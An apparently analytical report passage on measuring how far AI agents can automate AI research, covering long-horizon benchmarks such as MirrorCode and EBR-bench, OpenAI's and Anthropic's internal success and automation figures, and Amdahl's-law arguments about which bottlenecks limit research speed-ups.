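where *r*ᵢ is the reward of the agent's best solution (by validation score) during an interval, Δ*t*ᵢ is the length of the interval and *T* is the total time. An agent with a reward of 0.3 for six hours and 0.5 for the next 18 would score 0.45. The hidden reward can also fall. When Claude Fable 5.1 worked on making a language model run faster on ordinary processors, one of its submissions improved the validation score but did worse on the hidden test than an earlier one.

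To see how well the gains carry over, Bespoke Labs calculates the same time-weighted score from the validation results, *V*, and compares it with the hidden-test score, *T*:

relative gap = (V − T) / max(|V|, |T|)

If *V* is 0.50 and *T* is 0.45, the gap is 10%. A large gap is a warning, but as Bespoke Labs points out, it doesn't prove that the agent has tailored its solution to the validation set. The hidden test might simply be harder.

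Submitting more often didn't seem to help. Across models, the number of submissions had a weak negative correlation with the hidden-test score (−0.26). Bespoke Labs also had a language model classify 200 rounds from each model. In 55.5% of its rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol only adjusted the settings of an existing method, compared with 27.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 7.5% for Opus 5 and 7.0% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 and Astra were close overall, with Astra ahead for about the first three hours and Fable 5.1 narrowly ahead by the end. Less tuning may not be the cause of the better results. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 sometimes tested several variants privately before submitting one, so the count would miss some of their tuning.

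Bespoke Labs also checked whether the agents had learned anything that another run could use. It condensed the lessons from earlier runs into a one-sentence hint and gave it to a fresh agent limited to 200 turns. On 22 tasks, the average hidden-test reward of Opus 5 rose from 0.441 to 0.547, compared with 0.592 after a full run. For Muse Spark 1.3, it rose from 0.403 to 0.447, almost the same as its 0.449 after a full run. A lucky score can't help a later agent, so at least some of the original gains must have come from discoveries about the tasks.

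### When nobody can afford a second run

The speedrun's runs are short enough to repeat 42 times. At 192 GPU-hours per run, 42 runs would take 8,064 GPU-hours, nearly three times an InnovationEval agent's budget. Even well-funded teams often rely on single runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining* ran most of its configurations once because of the cost, and repeated only one on more seeds.

The noise in the repeated-data experiments differed 15-fold between settings on a single model, so an estimate of noise from a small model can be far off for a large one.

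*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a method that needs only one training run instead of several. The engineer scores the last few checkpoints of the run and calculates how much the scores vary. If a benchmark score jumps by two points from one checkpoint to the next, a two-point lead for a new recipe is very weak evidence that the recipe is better.

Comparing scores across a run's last checkpoints takes almost no extra effort, because the engineer has usually saved them anyway. But these checkpoints all share the same starting parameters and data order. Their scores can agree closely even if the run was unlucky, so steady scores don't show that a second run would reach a similar result.

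## Iterating over several days

An engineer with only enough compute for one training run at a time still has to decide what to do the next morning. If a new layer seemed to lower the loss by 0.01, they could repeat the run, try a larger model, look for a problem in the data or give up on the layer. Their choice will affect which experiments make sense the day after.

Over a week of research engineering, results keep changing the plan and sometimes the question. Translating a 900-page novel is also a long task, but the goal stays fixed and the translator always knows how many pages are left. An agent could be good at long tasks like translation and still be poor at research engineering.

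Mistakes also accumulate when no test exposes them. If an engineer makes ten decisions in a week, each building on the one before and each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. When a test exposes each mistake within minutes, the engineer can correct it before going on, so a longer task takes more time but isn't much more likely to fail.

### Rebuilding a program from its outputs

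The best public evidence on long work toward a fixed target comes from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR. An agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program on any input. Epoch AI wrote or collected hundreds to thousands of tests for each program, and the agent's version passes a test only if it prints exactly what the original prints. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so an agent can't succeed by storing the expected answers in a table. The agent can score its code against the visible tests at any time.

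This is far more work than fixing a GitHub issue. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) estimated that the hardest of the 25 programs would take an engineer without AI weeks to months. One of the easier ones is gotree, a toolkit for handling evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks a person would need between 2 and 17 weeks, so the size of the agent's advantage is unclear. The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests but failed one because of an unusual way of handling dates, so they did not strictly solve the task.

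On one of the largest programs, an agent worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. This shows that an agent can keep working for weeks, but not that its program was correct. No model can hold 19 days of work in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The scaffold therefore uses compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary whenever the window gets too full.

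Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the benchmark's paper as reporting at least one perfect run on 17 of the 25 programs and a score above 99% on four more. The agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also had trouble with a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives solve rates of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%.

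The two accounts seem to conflict on the largest programs. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of them, but according to the passage Clark quotes, Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. The most likely explanation is that the paper sometimes counts a near-perfect version as a success, as Epoch AI does for gotree, while The Decoder's rates require every test to pass.

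The original code may also have been in the models' training data, since the programs are open source. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents rebuilt some programs with no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild others with signs of it. It concludes that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped. On its leaderboard, an agent usually has to build each program twice, once in Go and once in Ada, a language with much less public code.

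Clark gives more weight to an agent's ability to learn how an unfamiliar program works by trying inputs and observing the results. This resembles research, because the agent has to choose informative inputs and revise its understanding of the program. But the original program responds to every input immediately, at almost no cost, and its responses stay the same from the first day to the last. A training run is slow and expensive, and its results can vary when it is repeated.

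### A record that explains its failures

When results keep changing the plan, an engineer needs to know what they have already tried and why they stopped. Here is an invented log from four days of work on a small language model:

| Day | Change | Result | Reason and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise the learning rate to 0.008 | The loss shot up at step 300 | The rate reached its peak after only 100 steps. Rejected; try again if the rate rises more slowly |
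| 2 | Double the batch size | Loss of 3.296, against 3.300 | Smaller than the noise. Undecided |
| 3 | Remove duplicated text from the training data | Loss of 3.270 | Kept; this is the new baseline |
| 4 | Let the learning rate rise over 1,000 steps | Loss of 3.269, with steadier training | Kept because it makes training more stable |

The change on day 4 removes the reason for rejecting the higher learning rate on day 1. An engineer who reads the log will notice this and try 0.008 again. If the day 1 entry had been only "0.008 failed", the engineer would have had no reason to retry it. The log also has to record the baseline for each comparison. A loss of 3.28 would have been a good result on day 2, but on day 4 it would mean something had gone wrong.

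People can rely partly on memory for this, but an agent loses whatever compaction leaves out. Suppose each experiment adds 5,000 tokens of code, output and reasoning, and the scaffold compacts at 250,000 tokens. The first compaction then comes after 50 experiments. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in METR's speedrun test, which at that rate would be enough to reach the limit 13 times. A summary tends to keep what looks important at the time, and on day 1 nobody could know that the 100 steps would matter. An agent can avoid this loss by writing its findings to a file, provided it records the right things, keeps them up to date and rereads them.

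Even with a good record, an engineer has to judge when to abandon a line of work. Suppose another day of tuning will almost certainly lower the loss by 0.001, while an untested idea has a 10% chance of lowering it by 0.02. On average, the new idea lowers the loss by 0.002, twice as much as the tuning. But nine times out of ten the day will bring no improvement, and the 10% is only a guess. An agent that continues whatever work last gave an encouraging result will keep tuning.

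Agents sometimes give up on an approach too early and sometimes persist with one too long. In the shadow evaluations, agents abandoned promising directions within hours, whereas the agents that Owen and Bye tested repeated nearly identical training runs after they had stopped making progress. In Prime Intellect's August study, however, the strongest models retested ideas that had failed earlier once their programs had changed, and some of those retests set new records.

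### From RE-Bench to NanoGPT-Bench

In 2024, AI agents did best against human experts when time was short. *RE-Bench* (2024), by Wijk, Lin, Becker and colleagues at METR, compared agents with 61 experts in seven research-engineering environments. In one, the contestant speeds up a GPU program, and in another, they use small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run. The experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, people were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents.

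A 32-hour human score is the best of four eight-hour attempts, each of which started from the beginning. Nobody worked on an environment for the full 32 hours. The result shows that people gained more than agents from additional attempts, partly because different experts had different ideas. It provides little evidence about whether one person or agent can build on earlier findings over several days.

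METR later added the seven environments to the tasks behind its time horizon, where newer models' results contribute to a single combined estimate. Its expenditure horizon is a similar measure in terms of money. The highest one in METR's speedrun test was enough to pay for about 22 hours of human work, whereas in RE-Bench people had overtaken agents by the eight-hour mark. This difference doesn't measure progress, because the tasks differ and the agents' budget in the speedrun also had to cover GPU time.

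*NanoGPT-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing sustained research because it measures agents against a long series of human improvements. Contestants in the speedrun start from the current record, so each improvement builds on the earlier ones. The AI company Intology tested how much of that progress the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, and a third agent called Autoresearch, could recover on their own. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, describes the human standard as five months of progress and notes that the agents had a fixed budget of H100 time. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 9.3% of that progress.

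The agents used most of their compute to tune hyperparameters. Claude Code and Autoresearch more often reasoned about changes to the algorithm, but tended not to implement them. We would expect this from an agent that always prefers a small, likely gain to a larger, doubtful one. The low score doesn't prove that the agents were worse than a person with the same budget, because the five months cover a whole community's work, including failed ideas that never appeared on the leaderboard. The digest also lists results for only two models.

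Other results from the same spring look much better. METR (2026) counted four recent speedrun records credited to AI agents by April. In May, Prime Intellect let Codex and Claude Code work on the contest's step-counting track for two weeks. They made about 10,000 runs, using roughly 14,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s. Both agents beat the human record of 2,990 steps, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930.

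Much of the contrast probably comes from what each contest allows. The step-counting track allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings, where agents already spend most of their effort. People working on training time have also gained much from new architectures and faster low-level code, which take longer to build and often make the program worse before they make it better. The agents' lead in the step-counting track was also brief. By the time of Prime Intellect's August study, the best human claim was 2,600 steps, although people may have learned from the agents' record.

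### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

A good researcher should get better at a problem over a week of working on it. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether agents do the same, using Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to know good strategies from training. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part that Epoch AI uses, so ten playthroughs would be about a week's work.

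An agent now usually plays ten times. The first eight games are for learning, and its score is the better of the last two. It gets the rulebook and can keep notes, which are the only way it can preserve particular facts across compactions. A game has 21 objectives, which the agent has to discover for itself. EBR-bench therefore falls between MirrorCode, where the agent can check its score at any time, and an open research question, where nobody has defined a score.

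In the first results, from Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the game up to 30 times each without improving. They started at a reasonable level, probably better than many beginners. An experienced human player had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives.

Their biggest tactical problem was fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. If a player draws about one card per round and loses another *f* to fatigue, a 24-card deck lasts

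rounds per day = 24 / (1 + f)

An expert keeps *f* to about 0.6 and gets 15 rounds. Random play has an *f* of 3.5 and lasts 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both averaged an *f* of 2.1, which gives 7.7 rounds, so they had about half as much time as an expert to complete objectives. This was detectable after one or two games, but their fatigue stayed high.

The agents also explored very little. Before each game a player builds a deck, and the strongest decks can achieve perhaps twice as much as the weakest. Even a rough classification gives 32 types of deck. The agents had good reason to try many of them, since most of their games were reserved for learning, but each model used one type in at least half of its learning games, and some never switched. Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through several of its learning games to reach the games that counted.

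Epoch AI then gave the agents a strategy guide written with an experienced player's advice. The guide raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes can't have been the whole problem. A later guide with more specific steps helped more, which suggests the agents found it easier to follow instructions than to apply general advice.

### Better notes by October

Three months later the results were quite different. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now measures learning by giving some agents ten games and others only two:

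learning score = best score after ten games − best score after two games

In both cases only the last two games count, and the agents with two games know they have no time to practise. Subtracting one score from the other removes the skill a model had at the start. In July, learning scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra games in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three.

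Epoch AI attributes the improvement partly to better notes. An outside audit in July found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested forcing the agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wanted to measure whether a model would do so without being told. More capable models have since taken better notes, but the benchmark doesn't separate the effect of the notes from the effects of compaction or better reasoning.

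The timing of compaction also affected scores. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives, when the scaffold compacted at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of its context window. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the same change. A larger window evidently isn't always an advantage, perhaps because some models have trouble using everything in it. Part of an agent's apparent ability to learn therefore depends on how someone configured its scaffold.

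GPT-6 Astra got the highest scores by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it achieve every objective in more than half of its attempts, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page about one of the benchmark's developers. Earlier models had played the same card without realising what it could do. The best of the 13 people who completed Epoch AI's human study had also used it, so the strategy was legitimate. Epoch AI banned the card anyway, because it let a player bypass fatigue and travel, the parts of the game that require broader learning. Researchers would welcome an agent that found such a shortcut in a training program, but the perfect scores don't show whether Astra learned the strategy from practice or worked it out from the rules.

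Practice beyond ten games has had little effect. Epoch AI tried 18 games but dropped the longer runs because they cost much more and changed the scores very little. It had also seen models try the same strategies repeatedly, so it added a version in which up to four subagents can play at once, to see whether this would lead to more exploration.

*Continual Learning Bench* arranges 301 tasks in six sequences, so that experience from earlier tasks can help with later ones. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) built it because they saw no high-quality benchmark for improvement through experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark with plain in-context learning, in which the model learns only from the text in its context. It earned an average reward of 0.196 at a cost of about $30. The same model in Claude Code, a full coding scaffold, earned 0.185 and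 cost about $39. The difference in reward is small, but it gives no reason to think that an elaborate scaffold will solve the memory problem by itself.

### Long tasks without a fixed target

Duration alone no longer seems to be much of an obstacle when an agent has a fixed target and can check its progress. Agents have rebuilt programs that would take a person weeks, and Claude Fable 5 was still finding improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun after more than eight days. The unsolved MirrorCode programs are a reason for caution, but agents may be failing on them for reasons other than length. A mathematics package, for example, requires difficult algorithms as well as a lot of code.

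Agents have also become better at revising a plan when they have a score to guide them. The evidence for this is newer and less certain. EBR-bench is one game, its learning scores come from a few attempts per model, and five objectives out of 21 is a useful gain but not mastery. Still, an engineer relying on the July results would have underestimated October's agents.

Agents get their weakest results on work that lasts for days and has no fixed target, and almost all the evidence for this comes from the shadow evaluations. The agents in those evaluations stopped looking for better questions well before their budget ran out, and they had no falling score to show them that this was a mistake. It isn't clear that more time would have helped them, or the agents in DeltaML-Bench that stopped early.

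These tests also differ in other ways, so a better experiment would change one thing at a time. MirrorCode's developers could alter the original program halfway through a run and see whether the agent finds out which of its earlier conclusions no longer hold. Or researchers could give agents the same open question for one day and for six, then ask reviewers who don't know the time limits to compare the papers, to see whether the extra days helped.

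A company can also avoid part of the problem by having an engineer read the agent's log each evening and set a target for the next day. The agent then needs to work alone for only a day at a time, and the engineer decides when to drop an idea or return to an old one. This works only if the agent records its work honestly and completely. An engineer who supervises 20 agents would also have to read 20 logs every evening.

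## Which omissions matter most for judging AI research automation

A coding benchmark can leave out many skills harmlessly and still give a misleading picture of research because it leaves out one or two others. For example, an engineer who supervises 20 agents can rewrite their unclear memos, but if the agents pursue the wrong question, all 20 can waste the day.

### Three tests for an omitted skill

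An omitted skill matters more if a lot of other research can't proceed without it. For example, nobody can start reinforcement learning until someone has built an environment, whereas a late memo usually delays only its readers.

Omitting a skill matters less if quick trial and error can replace it. An agent that is poor at choosing learning rates can try 50 of them overnight, provided that each run takes minutes and the score is trustworthy. That approach is impractical for choosing between projects that take six months each.

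An omission also matters less if coding scores already predict the missing skill. No task in SWE-bench Verified requires an agent to write a program that loads training data, but an agent that can fix bugs in Django can probably write one, so we would learn little from a separate test.

The table applies these tests to the skills that issue-resolution tasks leave out. The entries are judgments, and someone who trains very large models would reasonably change a few of them.

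| Skill | Does much research wait on it? | Can cheap repetition replace it? | Do coding scores predict it? | Importance of the omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question and a measure | Yes. Every later step depends on the choice | Rarely. Comparing attempts already requires a measure | No. Agents in the shadow evaluations coded well, but the authors rejected both papers | Very high |
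| Designing experiments | Yes. An unfair baseline can spoil a whole study | Partly. Search works once people have set up a fair comparison | Poorly. Agents in InnovationEval ran many experiments but recovered little of a known gain | High |
| Managing compute | At large scale. A bad choice can waste millions of dollars | Only when runs are short | Unclear. METR's expenditure horizon comes from runs of under two minutes | High for large models, low for small ones |
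| Finding silent bugs | Yes. One bug can invalidate every run that contains it | Partly. Automatic checks are cheap, but repeating a run repeats the bug | Partly. Practice on planted bugs also improved a model's SWE-bench Lite score | High |
| Handling faults on large clusters | Only at companies that train the largest models | No. A rare fault may never recur | Unclear. No public benchmark includes live faults of this kind | Moderate, since ordinary automation handles most failures |
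| Interpreting noisy results | Yes. The interpretation determines what to try next | Yes, if the team can afford repeats | Poorly. Models with similar ideas handled noise very differently in Prime Intellect's study | Moderate, but high for single large runs |
| Changing course over days | Yes, in open-ended projects | Partly. Restarts help if a score shows which attempt was best | Partly. Agents can code for weeks, but mainly toward a fixed target | High |
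| Building environments and inference systems | Yes. Many experiments can't start without them | Partly. An agent can time its code after every change, but can't easily check that an environment rewards the right behaviour | Less well than one might expect. OpenAI's agents fail at most of these tasks | High |
| Explaining results | Somewhat. Colleagues act on what they read | No. Ten misleading reports are no better than one | No. Only the patch counts | Moderate |

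Choosing a question and a measure ranks highest because leaving it out is a serious omission by all three tests. Interpreting noisy results ranks lower than its difficulty suggests, because an agent that has enough compute for eight runs doesn't need much insight to avoid being misled by a single run.

The answers about coding scores are the least certain. Most of the evidence comes from agents that code well but fail at something else, which shows that coding skill isn't enough for research, not that the two skills are unrelated. The models that handled noise best in the NanoGPT speedrun are probably also among the best programmers, so a higher coding score could still indicate better research skills.

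### Why a small share of the work can matter

Suppose AI does a fraction *p* of research work *s* times as fast as people do, while people do the rest at their old speed. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 60% of the work ten times as fast, the job takes 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. Even if AI finished its part instantly, the speed-up would be only 2.5 times.

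| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

In the 60% case, the work left to people now fills 87% of the time. Doubling the AI's speed again would raise the speed-up only from 2.2 to 2.3, while helping people do their part twice as fast would raise it to 3.8. As the last row shows, even a skill that once took only one-twentieth of a researcher's time would limit the speed-up to 20, however fast AI did everything else.

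The parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this happened at Anthropic, where human review of code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it. OpenAI likewise expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

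The formula could also explain why Anthropic's staff report working 12 times as fast while its models improve only about twice as fast as before. If the staff were 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, they would be about twice as fast overall. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the polls behind the 12-fold figure very weak evidence, partly because staff answered them with little effort.

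### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that every piece of research needs the same mix of work, and that more of one kind can't make up for less of another. Both assumptions fail when coding becomes fast. A team that used to spend a week choosing between two methods may now build and test both. The team has then replaced some of its thinking, which the formula counts in the fixed 40%, with code and compute, so the real speed-up is larger than 2.2.

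Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined a case where the mix of coding and other work seems to have changed. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If every result needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, the extra code would mean eight times as much research. But a commenter on Kwa's note pointed out that if other work had taken half the time, even instant coding could only double research output. An eightfold rise in research output would require coding to have taken at least 87.5% of the time. More likely, people now write more code for each result, or a line of code is worth less than it used to be.

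Kwa assumes that the newer code is as good and as concise as the old. Under that assumption, all of his economic models imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. He notes that others at METR disagree.

The formula can also overstate the speed-up, because it leaves out the time people spend checking AI's work. If checking takes a tenth of the job's original time, the total in the 60% case rises from 0.46 to 0.56 and the speed-up falls to 1.8.

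A more serious problem is that the formula counts only time. Suppose half of a team's projects used to be worth doing. The team then lets AI choose the questions and do most of the work. It now finishes projects 2.2 times as fast, but only a fifth of them are worth doing, so it gets about 13% fewer useful results than before.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how agents perform at an AI company's own research. In September 2026, it said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI grouped the tasks its researchers gave agents by how long a person would probably need, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but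 over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcomes were too uncertain for the classifier to judge. These tasks were probably less like GitHub issues than the ones it kept, so the published rates may be too high for research as a whole.

In November, OpenAI followed with *The jagged frontier*, which extended the measurements to October. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the results by task length in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

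| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. The next table combines figures from iXBT, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), and Udinmwen's TechRadar report, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

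| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference systems | 25% |

A success rate of 46% is useful to someone who checks the work, but it is far too low for an unsupervised project. If a project consisted of five such tasks and success on each were independent, an agent would complete all five about 2% of the time.

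In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates how long a task can be before agents fail more than one time in five. He gets about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after allowing for impossible requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes from similar Google data. Estimates that extend METR's time horizon with general capability scores are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. The rest could reflect messier work in the OpenAI and Google data, a difference that coding benchmarks tend to miss.

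### Researchers choose what to delegate

These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't measure success at research as a whole. Suppose agents succeed at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers give them 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. The overall success rate is 76%. The agents then improve to 95% and 40%, so researchers give them 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones. The overall rate falls to 62%, even though the agents have improved at both kinds of task.

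The rate can also rise even if the agents don't improve, because researchers may learn what agents can't do and stop asking them to do it. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain part of the rise since March.

Delegation also makes it hard to compare different kinds of work. The analysis that researchers hand over may be a simple calculation, while the inference code they hand over is a real engineering problem. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by the phases in Epoch AI's taxonomy, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. A planning score would mean little if researchers keep nearly all of that work for themselves.

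Researchers are certainly delegating more to agents. According to iXBT, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from $1,500 in September. The tenth who used agents most reached about $23,000. On average, researchers ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day that month. These figures measure input, so an agent that spends all night on a hopeless idea raises them as much as an agent that succeeds.

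### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas for two recent models came from. According to Infobae, researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. AI models had helped carry out the ideas.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the November report, the answers were more mixed. Pre-training researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

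These answers depend on memory and on what each person counts as a main idea. One researcher might see the suggestion that made an idea work as a minor correction, while another might see it as the real discovery. Still, people on different teams described the first model similarly, and the change with the second model was limited to one area of research.

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute, iXBT reports. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that agents do more than save researchers a little typing.

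The same researchers still thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. Some complained of "AI slop", poor work that people have to review closely before using it in larger experiments.

Self-reports of this kind tend to overstate AI's benefits. In a survey of AI users that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated their gains. METR's early look at respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

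### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic tries to measure all of its research, including work that people chose to do themselves. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, with people supervising, according to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 internal records and arranged them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated its level of automation on Epoch AI's scale.

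One Claude model gathered the evidence about Claude's role, and another graded it. Using a separate model protects against some errors, but both models could make the same mistakes. For instance, both might give too much weight to the agent's long written record and too little to a colleague's short remark that changed the plan. People could check for this by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

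Even if the 26% figure were perfectly accurate, it would not be the *p* in the speed-up formula. If AI instantly did 26% of the work and nothing else changed, research would speed up by a factor of only about 1.35. But Anthropic also says that AI does at least large chunks of the task in more than 90% of its work. If AI made 26% of the work ten times as fast and another 64% twice as fast, and left 10% unchanged, the total time would be 0.026 + 0.32 + 0.10, or about 0.45 of the original, for a speed-up of about 2.2. In this example, most of the time saved comes from work that people still direct closely.

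### Hard engineering and easy monitoring

In OpenAI's figures, agents had their lowest success rates in writing inference code and building environments, both of which are engineering, and did much better at analysis. This doesn't fit neatly with a popular reading of the evidence, that AI has learned to do the engineering and lacks only judgment.

A programmer can describe the goal of inference code precisely, and the agent can still fail. Building an environment means writing code, but it also takes judgment, so the low score on that task could be evidence for the popular reading as much as against it.

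The high success rate for monitoring, 79%, doesn't show how often OpenAI's agents catch the rare fault that would ruin a run. If only 5% of checks involve a real fault, a program that always reported a healthy run would be right 95% of the time without catching any. The agents surely do more than that, but the success rate doesn't measure how much more.

Other evidence suggests that agents are good at some kinds of troubleshooting. OpenAI reports that several teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and that attendance fell during 2026. One team stopped holding them. Questions in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and they apparently did not move to another channel run by people. So agents could be poor at building research systems but useful for repairing existing ones, which is closer to fixing a GitHub issue.

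### The case that engineering is most of the work

Five of Owen's eight interviewees thought in 2024 that an agent able to implement well-defined experiments would significantly speed up AI research. On this view, people have always had more ideas than they could test, so a company with fast, cheap engineering could make much faster progress even if its agents generated no research ideas. Kwa calculated the effect of coding agents alone as more than a doubling of researchers' output.

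The best evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Infobae, METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that about 80% of the recent acceleration came from AI use. Since staff mostly used AI as an assistant, that would mean human judgment combined with AI engineering was enough to roughly double the pace.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic defines this as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

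The strongest reply is that much of the acceleration may have other causes. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, which answers one version of this objection, but spending also pays for staff, data and experiments. METR itself cautions that its index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

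Even if AI did cause the doubling, that wouldn't fully establish the engineering view. Under the formula, a company can double its speed by automating half of the work, and the other half may be very different.

### The case that research taste is the limit

Research taste is the ability to judge which questions, ideas and results deserve further work. Many of OpenAI's researchers think agents lack it. According to gentic.news's summary of *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic similarly sees choosing problems and recognising dead ends as the human advantage "for now".

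People supplied nearly all the main ideas for OpenAI's recent models and do almost all of the high-level planning, which supports this position. The two rejected papers from the shadow evaluations support it too. Under the speed-up formula, such a limit would matter even if choosing a direction took only an hour a week.

One counterargument is that models' research taste is improving too. Anthropic compared what people did next in real research sessions with what a model would have done. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026, gentic.news reports. But choosing the next step in a session is much easier than choosing the project, because someone has already decided what the session is for. An OpenAI pre-training researcher was confident of having better taste than AI, but not confident that this would last long.

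Automated research may also require less research taste than human research does. Anthropic's alignment agents did about as well with their own ideas as with human ones, so a company with enough compute and a trustworthy way to score results might make up for its agents' poor taste by testing far more ideas.

### The case that compute is the limit

Suppose a team has 100,000 GPU-hours a week and each experiment takes 192 GPU-hours. The team can run about 520 experiments a week. If agents start proposing 5,200 a week, the team can still run only about 520, so faster coding no longer helps.

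OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. According to gentic.news, Anthropic's essay describes a future in which AI builds its own successors and compute determines how fast this happens. In the survey, OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of their colleagues but only 30% of their compute for the same agents, which suggests that they value a given share of compute more than the same share of staff.

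An accidental experiment at OpenAI offers further support. In August, new security rules restricted work on Astra, and the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on models of its class fell by 59.2% the following week. Researchers quickly used the freed GPUs for other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. They evidently had other experiments waiting, but this doesn't show how valuable those experiments were, and a team will usually find some use for idle GPUs.

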